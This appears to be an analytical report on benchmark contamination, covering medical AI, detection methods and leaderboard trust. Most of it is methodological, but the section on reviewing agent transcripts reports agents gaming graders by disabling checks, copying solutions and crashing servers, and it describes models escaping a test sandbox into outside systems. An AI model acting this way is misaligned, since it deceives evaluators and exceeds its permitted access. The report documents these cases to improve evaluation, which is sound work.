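Only the first group and repeated patients closely resemble contamination. Leaving out borderline cases would produce a shift gap, because it makes a test too easy even for a model that has never seen any of the test cases. The 294 studies are therefore good evidence that careless testing is widespread, but not that leaked test items caused the problem in each one.

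Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study gives clearer evidence. Political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the 12 studies they found that had complete code and data. Four had errors, and these were the only four that claimed that complex models did better.

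In one study, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test cases reached the model. Another used inputs that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case where war broke out a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

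The leaks had therefore changed a scientific conclusion as well as inflating a few scores. However, this was a failure in research, not in a released product. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that engineers can detect leakage by releasing a model on a small scale and watching how it performs, whereas a scientific paper may rely entirely on the test score.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to warn staff which patients were at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model had an AUC of 0.63 among their hospital's patients, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

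Part of the difference came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A test at one hospital could therefore be a poor guide to how well the model would work at another.

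Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as an input was a further cause. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions. This resembles using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. It counts as leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense, but testing the model on new patients would not remove it.

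Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust the model using its own records. Epic's internal tests gave it an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after setting it to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients who developed sepsis | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
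|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version's reported score held up this time. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025. In the cases it caught, the new version also tended to warn before doctors acted, with a typical lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems, measured from the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

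A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not develop it. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each health system, because Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet.

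The model's measured performance also depends on which predictions researchers count. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, but most evaluations use only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. With the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they used every prediction.

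Hospital staff see warnings as they arrive, not one summary score at the end of a stay, so the lower figure may be closer to their experience. But Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.83, when they counted every prediction over the whole stay.

### Medical exams without the right answer

Language models score highly on medical exams. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 95.2% on questions from the three stages of the US medical licensing exam, and concludes from this that the model is ready for high-stakes clinical reasoning.

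In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested whether medical benchmark scores depend on familiar answers. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MedQA and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the altered questions. All six models tested did worse on those 68 than on the original versions.

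| Model | Original questions | Correct answer replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that models rely on patterns rather than reasoning, and warn that a system like Llama would be unreliable with unfamiliar patients.

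The experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to contamination. A model that had memorised an answer would struggle when that answer was removed, but the altered questions are also harder. A similar change lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU-CF by 4.5 points, even though those questions were meant to be new. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might also have done worse on them.

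GPT-5 shows a related weakness on questions about medical images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that the model still got 37.7% of the questions right with the images removed. When the researchers also replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. If it had simply memorised the answers, it should still have been able to pick them. It seems instead to have used the original set of options to make an educated guess.

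When GPT-5 could see the images, the same change raised its score instead, from 66.3% to 90.9%, because it could easily eliminate the unrelated options. A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on which wrong answers are offered, and real patients don't come with a list of answers to choose from. These experiments are good evidence that exam scores are fragile, but none measured how the models perform in a clinic.

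### Doctors working with a language model

Clinical trials come closer to real use, and their results depend on the doctor as well as the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In the first, GPT-4 did well on its own, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the second, on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

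Less experienced users may gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others.

The trials above all measured performance on tests rather than patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that tracked whether patients' treatment failed. In 16 Kenyan clinics, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from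 45% lower to 8% higher, so there may have been no benefit.

The model may still have given good advice. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers found no sign that the model harmed patients. But a hospital that expected much healthier patients because of the model's near-perfect exam score would probably be disappointed. The difference between the exam and trial results could come from less tidy cases, from advice that staff did not need or follow, or from the stricter standard of judging by patients' health. The trial does not separate these causes, and it gives no evidence that contamination contributed.

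### Where a clean test set would have helped

Researchers would have avoided the mistaken conclusions about civil war prediction if they had used a clean test set and removed the inputs that gave away the outcome. Complex models would then have shown almost no advantage over simpler ones.

Removing duplicates from BigVul would have corrected only part of the error for vulnerability detectors, because most of the dataset's "vulnerable" labels were wrong. COVID-19 researchers could have avoided the inflated scores that overlapping images caused by keeping each patient's scans in only one part of the data. But the models that relied on markers and body position had already passed a test on held-out X-rays, so researchers needed images from other hospitals to expose that problem.

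The first Epic model needed a better definition of sepsis, and it needed testing at each hospital that planned to use it. A clean test might have helped with the altered exam questions, but Bedi and colleagues would have needed new questions of the same difficulty to find out. Even a clean exam could not have predicted the results in Kenya, because it would have tested the model without the clinical officers or their patients.

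## Whether developers can detect contamination before release

If developers knew how many points contamination had added to a score, they could subtract them and avoid false confidence in how well the model generalises. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report that Nourbakhsh and colleagues' systematic review of 55 studies found no detection method that is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Developers can therefore rarely rule contamination out. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level AI is impossible, add that this doesn't mean every high score is contaminated.

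### Searching for the questions

The most direct method is to search the training data for test questions. The usual filters look for shared runs of words, so they work only if a leaked question keeps its wording. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the tenth word, so changing that word hides the question from a filter that looks for 13-word matches. This is why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed about 90% or more of the reworded duplicates.

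Outsiders usually have to search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question if the top results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. But a question can be on the web without being in a model's training data. They also estimated that contamination added about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring whether models did better on the flagged questions.

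### Shuffling the questions

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that doesn't require access to a model's training data. In many benchmarks, the order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the whole file may have learned which question follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

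The auditor first calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation many times. If the model finds *k* of *n* shuffled orders at least as likely as the published one, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

Suppose the auditor tries 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them at least as high a probability as the published order. The p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would reach the top three only 3% of the time. The result is evidence of a leak, but it doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the model is clean. An auditor who checks 100 clean benchmarks and treats every p-value of 0.05 or less as a leak should expect about five false alarms.

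This test suits leaks like the one in ERNIE, where the model often continued with the next questions from the same file. It misses questions that leaked one at a time, and files that the developer shuffled before training. It can also raise a false alarm if the published order isn't arbitrary, such as when the questions run from easy to hard. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most closed models give outsiders only the output text.

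### Probing for memorised text

Some probes need only the output text. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of the same 513 questions, told the model which answer was correct, and asked it to write the missing option. In a second probe, they removed a long word from the question and asked the model to fill it in. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact missing word. On average, the probes flagged 72.5% of the questions, more than five times as many as the web search.

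Much of this difference could come from good guesses. If two of the options are "increases" and "stays the same", a model can guess that the missing one is "decreases". Reddy and Karmakar compared their results with random guessing, but they needed to compare them with how often models fill such gaps in questions they have never seen. Their result for DeepSeek-R1 is especially doubtful. The model never reproduced a missing word or a whole option, yet it partly matched 76.6% of the options. It also answered only 29.2% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so the scoring program may have been misreading its output.

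Other probes measure how predictable each question is to the model, as the GSM1k researchers did with GSM8K. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* tested three assumptions behind such methods and found that the methods could do no better than random guessing on pretraining data. A 2025 thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, tested detection techniques on mathematics questions that had leaked naturally during pretraining. None was reliable, and combining them did not help significantly.

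A sign of contamination that is too faint to detect in one question may still be detectable across hundreds. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for checking a whole dataset at once. In one experiment, they ran 32 checks on models with known training data, and half of the checks used text the models had trained on.

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. It was right in 28 checks.
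- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a small language model write artificial texts for the comparison. It was right in 12, because a few thousand examples were too few to train a convincing writer.
- CoDeC measures whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it more or less confident. It was right in 16, because it judged that the models had trained on everything.

The methods were right in 201 of the 335 checks (60%) across all 25 models. Even LLM Dataset Inference gave false positives when the comparison texts differed in style from the suspect ones. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

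### When a detector finds nothing

If a detector finds no contamination, either the benchmark is clean or the detector was too weak to find it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate how likely the second explanation is. Let *e* be the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations, and *m* the number of questions checked. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest leaked share that an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting is about

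α ≈ 2.5/(*e*√*m*).

If 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions (20%) have leaked, a fairly good detector with *e* = 0.5 would find the leak about 72% of the time, but a weak one with *e* = 0.2 would find it only about 23% of the time. A developer using the weak detector would usually see no sign of the contamination.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the auditor has a large matched set of unseen questions. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula was inaccurate for small numbers of questions, and recommend simulating the actual test in advance. When they deliberately contaminated a small model, exact copies left the clearest traces and paraphrases weaker ones.

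### How later training hides a leak

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten contamination detectors on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary problems plus worked solutions to half the questions from six benchmarks. It scored 8.8 points higher on average than a model finetuned on the ordinary problems alone. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, using only problems from outside the benchmarks.

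The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a leaked question as more suspicious than an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. LiRA, the best of the ten detectors, assumes the tester knows what kind of training data was used. Loss measures only how much probability the model assigns to its own answers.

| Stage | Contaminated model's score | Clean model's score | LiRA's AUC | Loss's AUC |
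|---|---|---|---|---|
| After finetuning | 47.2% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 75.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 40.5% | 80.1% | 61.3% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the inflation from 8.8 to 5.0 points, but it also made the leak harder to detect. After more reinforcement learning, Loss and similar detectors did about as well as guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a standard limit on how strongly any single attempt can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC of Loss fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

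Detection was even harder when the leak came at the end of training. The researchers took four models that could already reason well and finetuned them only on worked solutions to half of the questions in each benchmark. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but even LiRA's AUC averaged only 58.7%. The models had become more confident on both the leaked and unseen halves, which left little difference for the detectors to find. The usual comparison with a clean subset failed in the same way when Olmo 3's gains on MuSR carried over to unseen mysteries.

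A detector with an AUC of 58.7% on single questions may still be useful for a whole benchmark. If its scores follow a bell curve, that AUC corresponds to an *e* of about 0.31, and Shihab and colleagues' formula implies that about 250 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-leaked test. But AIME, one of the six benchmarks, has only 30 questions a year.

Wang and colleagues mainly worry about developers who contaminate their models on purpose. These developers mislead their customers but know that their own scores are inflated. The result also matters for honest developers, because ordinary reinforcement learning could hide an accidental leak from them.

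### Fresh questions and score confidence

A fresh test matched to the original benchmark measures the inflation directly and needs no access to the model's data or probabilities. However, the new questions may be harder, and the comparison doesn't detect practice that raises scores on both sets. The same problems complicated the remakes of GSM8K and MMLU.

A check that takes less work is to compare a model's scores on benchmark questions published before and after its training data ends. If it does much worse on the later questions, the earlier ones may have leaked. But *Test of Time* (2026) shows that this pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had shown a clear drop on later problems, which disappeared for the same models after a language model transformed the questions. A steady score over time is therefore weak evidence that a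 model is uncontaminated.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting each benchmark score with a measure of how far it can be trusted. It defines Δ as a model's expected benchmark score minus its score on questions that are as free of contamination as possible. Score confidence falls as the size of Δ grows, so two models that both score 80% can deserve different levels of trust. The distinction is useful, but the paper's audit does not measure Δ.

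In the audit, one copy of a model passes a question to a second copy, which has to answer without seeing the original. In the clean condition, the first copy passes on the whole question as faithfully as it can. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each delete some information, reword the rest and add irrelevant details, and the second copy receives all their versions. Song and colleagues argue that noise shouldn't improve the score, so if it does, the fragments have probably helped the model recall the benchmark.

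In a test of 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using one noisy version changed 112 wrong answers to right and 150 right answers to wrong, which lowered the average score by about 3 points. Using nine versions changed 180 wrong answers to right and 116 right answers to wrong, which raised the average by about 5 points. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score at all nine settings, while DeepSeek-Chat did so at only one.

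A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the nine partial versions may together contain most of the question, and they give the model nine chances to restate it helpfully. The clean condition gives it only one, and a single copy can also make mistakes. Song and colleagues had no model known to be clean and no fresh questions, so the audit can't distinguish revived memories from the benefit of seeing a question several times. A developer who marked down a model because of this audit might be penalising it for combining information well.

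### Reviewing what agents did

None of these methods can detect an agent that looks up answers during the test. Evaluators need to read the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and commands, to find that. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the agency used language models to read its large archive of transcripts. Three models received each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

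The table separates grader gaming from answers found during the test, which Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination.

| Benchmark | Type | What agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Solution contamination | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabled checks or added code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
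| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages across models, and a few models did most of the cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o3 was responsible for both cases of code lookup and o4-mini for all five cases of grader gaming, which affected 1% of its 498 tasks. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one challenge, and none succeeded.

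Copied answers could hardly have changed the scores of the 2025 models in these transcripts. This may not hold for newer models or other test conditions, since one leading model later gained about 16 points on SWE-Bench Pro by copying solutions from GitHub.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that, in response, the agency now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It also rewrote unclear instructions. Agents on CVE-Bench, for instance, had not been told that they must use the specified flaw. CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not, so their scores were not strictly comparable.

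Models can break out of even an offline test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether this break-in gave the models an answer key, and that the transcripts had been altered. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how common such escapes are. But it shows that evaluators of very capable agents also need to monitor the boundary of the test environment without relying on the agents' own records.

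### What developers can check and outsiders can't

A developer with the training data can search it by meaning as well as by wording, trace a leaked question to its source and remove it before training, as NVIDIA did with translated mathematics problems. Ideally, the developer would measure how many points a leak added by retraining the model without the leaked questions, but this is rarely affordable for a large model.

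Developers who have all their training data can still miss contamination if they don't look for the right thing. The Soofi S developers had all of theirs, but outsiders noticed the reworded GPQA questions after the dataset was published. Many other developers lack some of the relevant data, because they start from another company's model or train on another model's answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak through such answers.

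Outsiders can sometimes prove that a leak happened. When OpenAI prompted other companies' models about SWE-bench Verified, the models reproduced reference fixes, which was convincing evidence that they had been trained on them. But outsiders can't prove that a model is uncontaminated, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting "no contamination detected" treat the result as limited by their method and access.

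### Canary strings, dated questions and private tests

A canary string is a unique random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can remove any document containing the code from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can reproduce it. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could both reproduce the canary from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. This shows that the code was in their training data, but not that the questions were, because the code also appears in documents that discuss it. Developers also can't use a canary to find questions that were copied without it.

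Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by what leaks, which can be the question itself, the material its author used, the later outcome of an event it asks about, or the general pattern of such questions. In a fifth type, the model finds the answer during the test. The table applies this classification to the main safeguards and shows exact and reworded copies separately.

| What gives the answer away | Canary string | Questions newer than the training data | Private test set |
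|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the test file | Prevented if developers filter for the code | Prevented | Prevented while the file stays secret |
| Reworded question | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented while the questions stay secret |
| Source material, such as a published case report | Not prevented | Prevented only if the source is new too | Not prevented |
| Outcome of a past event | Not prevented | Prevented if the outcome is also new | Not prevented |
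| Familiar pattern of question | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Answer found during the test | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented only if the answer isn't online or in the test environment |

Questions dated after a model's training cutoff prevent the most kinds of contamination during training, but only until the next model trains on newer data, so benchmark makers have to keep writing more. Private questions last longer if evaluators can keep them secret, which is difficult when testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

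A developer can combine these safeguards by keeping half of a new benchmark private, as Zhao and colleagues did with MMLU-CF, and running any agents offline. The private half also provides the matched unseen questions that the best statistical detectors need. To deal with familiar patterns, Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding before the test how to vary the questions, such as by changing names and numbers, and reporting scores on both the original and the varied questions.

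## Whether release and purchase decisions rest on contaminated scores

An undetected leak does harm only if someone acts on the inflated score. The argument about false security therefore depends on a developer releasing a model, or a buyer choosing it, because of that score. Benchmark scores clearly influence both kinds of decision, but it is much harder to find a decision that would have gone the other way with a clean score.

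### Scores in launches and purchases

Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that SWE-bench Verified scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and companies' plans for adopting AI. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that companies had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) describe leaderboards as essential tools for software teams choosing another company's model.

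Benchmark scores can be a routine part of a release or purchase decision without determining it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers. All eight doubted that leaderboards were trustworthy, and seven knew that developers can game fixed benchmarks, but all of them still used leaderboards as a rough guide. Eight researchers can't represent corporate buyers, but their answers show that people can use a score without fully believing it.

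The most vivid accounts of misled buyers are hypothetical. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales deck and reorganises a team around the model. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes an imaginary programmer who switches to a model that scored 92% and gets the same or worse results. Both stories are plausible, and METR also warns that a naive reading of benchmark scores can make agents seem more useful than they are.

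Developers seem less likely to be misled by their own coding scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that both companies kept reporting the scores. The footnotes suggest that the developers didn't fully trust these scores, although a buyer who saw only the headline might have.

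### When a high score is a warning

OpenAI says that accurate evaluations matter for its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It adds that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to use. SWE-bench Verified measured abilities that OpenAI tracked under the framework, so the benchmark's faults could have affected deployment and safety decisions as well as marketing.

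Contamination can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When a developer tests whether a model can write dangerous software, leaked test questions make the model look more capable than it is, and the developer might add unnecessary safeguards or delay the release. Faulty tests that reject correct answers are the greater risk here, because they hide an ability the model has.

Contamination creates false security when a high score counts in favour of release. A model would score misleadingly well if it had trained on the questions that test whether it refuses harmful requests, as would an attack detector that had trained on the attacks in its test. OpenAI's statements show that it uses evaluations in its safety decisions, but they include no example of a decision distorted by this kind of contamination.

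### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-known misleading score at a major launch came from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena on which users submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick's second-place ranking there, but the ranked model was an experimental chat version, different from the one Meta had released. The case involved neither leaked questions nor a fixed set of answers.

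The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and emoticons, and dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The 30-place gap between the two versions exaggerates their difference in quality, because many models had almost the same score. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters, and announced policy changes to prevent a repeat (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

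*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the launch. A few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but they based their analysis on records of about two million votes.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants gives an inflated score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 models have the same true rating, and their measured ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Further votes on that model would gradually correct the error, but they wouldn't help a buyer who receives a different model.

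Outsiders usually can't tell how many variants a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) therefore describes a way to calculate whether hidden selection among variants could account for a published lead, given stated assumptions about the selection. Even if it could, the lead may still be real, and the result is not evidence that the company tested anything in secret.

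Singh and colleagues also found an effect closer to shallow generalisation. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Real users may welcome some of that gain, since they also like well-presented answers. But the gain would still mislead a buyer who took the ranking as a measure of general ability.

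Meta denied having trained Llama 4 on test sets. In an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had had little to do with the company's language models for years. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg may have believed the inflated results, or he may just have been angry about the bad publicity.

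Llama 4 also did badly on some tasks after its release. On a test of understanding long stories, Maverick scored 28.1% with 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ranking based on short chats couldn't have predicted whether the model would do well or badly on this test. Meta blamed some of the early complaints on outside services that had not yet set the model up properly. The case shows that a company can promote a score its product doesn't achieve, but not that the score caused the release or that a clean test set would have prevented the disappointment.

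### What large developers know besides the score

A large developer has evidence about its model besides public benchmark scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a private coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also report results on internal tests. Questions kept inside a company are less likely to leak into training data, though its own staff could still tune models to them, and outsiders cannot check the results.

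OpenAI also uses GDPval, a test of professional work. Experts write its tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which addresses both leaks and poor automatic grading. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Developers can also try a model on real users before releasing it. Private testing on Chatbot Arena also allows this, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for it. They object to companies being able to hide bad results, and recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

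All this makes it unlikely that the largest developers release a model simply because they believe a high public score. Contamination could still mislead them, though. If it raises several scores together, and an internal test contains similar questions, the results can seem to confirm one another.

### What buyers and small developers can check

Many buyers have none of these resources. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect the training data, and may have chosen the model from a public ranking. Errors in the ranking matter more to such a buyer than inflation that raises every model's score equally.

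Grading errors, like contamination, can make a leaderboard rank models in the wrong order. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, so the leaderboard graded only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining attempts by the benchmark's own rules, the gap closed. A buyer who had paid for the specialised agent because of that gap would have been misled by a grading error unrelated to training data.

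A buyer can learn a lot from a small trial. In the invented example of a model announced at 67% that succeeds for users only 35% of the time, a buyer who tested it on 50 of their own tasks could measure the true rate to within about 13 points either way, which is easily enough to expose the shortfall, whether it comes from contamination, unfamiliar inputs or stricter standards. But 50 tasks would be far too few to choose between two models whose true success rates differ by 3 points. Buyers are most likely to fall back on a public ranking when the candidates are this close, and a few points of contamination can then reverse the order.

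### European and American guidance

Formal rules on testing reach only some of these decisions. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes model evaluations as essential throughout a model's life, and its signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The chapter covers only models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the chapter say they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Most small developers are therefore outside its scope, as are companies that only buy models.

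One of the Code's main aims for testing is to avoid results that are too low. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must test models in ways that minimise under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out what a model can do. They might give a model more computing time, better tools or further finetuning. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, but it does not protect a buyer who worries that a model is less capable than its score suggests.

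In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2. NIST wants the guide to support valid, transparent and reproducible tests, and notes that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. A Princeton University comment on the draft (2026) describes these practices as voluntary. On contamination, NIST has separately warned about models that find the answers during a test.

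Another best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), appears on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute. It does not cover how to interpret results, which is the step where a developer or buyer would mistake a contaminated score for evidence that a model generalises.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report:

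- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
- which unstated requirements the tests enforce
- what the makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks. Even OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks don't meet this standard, because the company published its findings without identifying the tasks it had judged to be broken.

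Much of the cost of an audit trail is expert labour, which small benchmark makers might struggle to pay for. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro alone took 1,430 task reviews by software engineers. Experts also disagree, so an audit trail would contain many debatable decisions. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two researchers independently made 117 judgements about possible contamination in nine set-ups from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, and agreed on 90 (76.9%) before discussing the rest.

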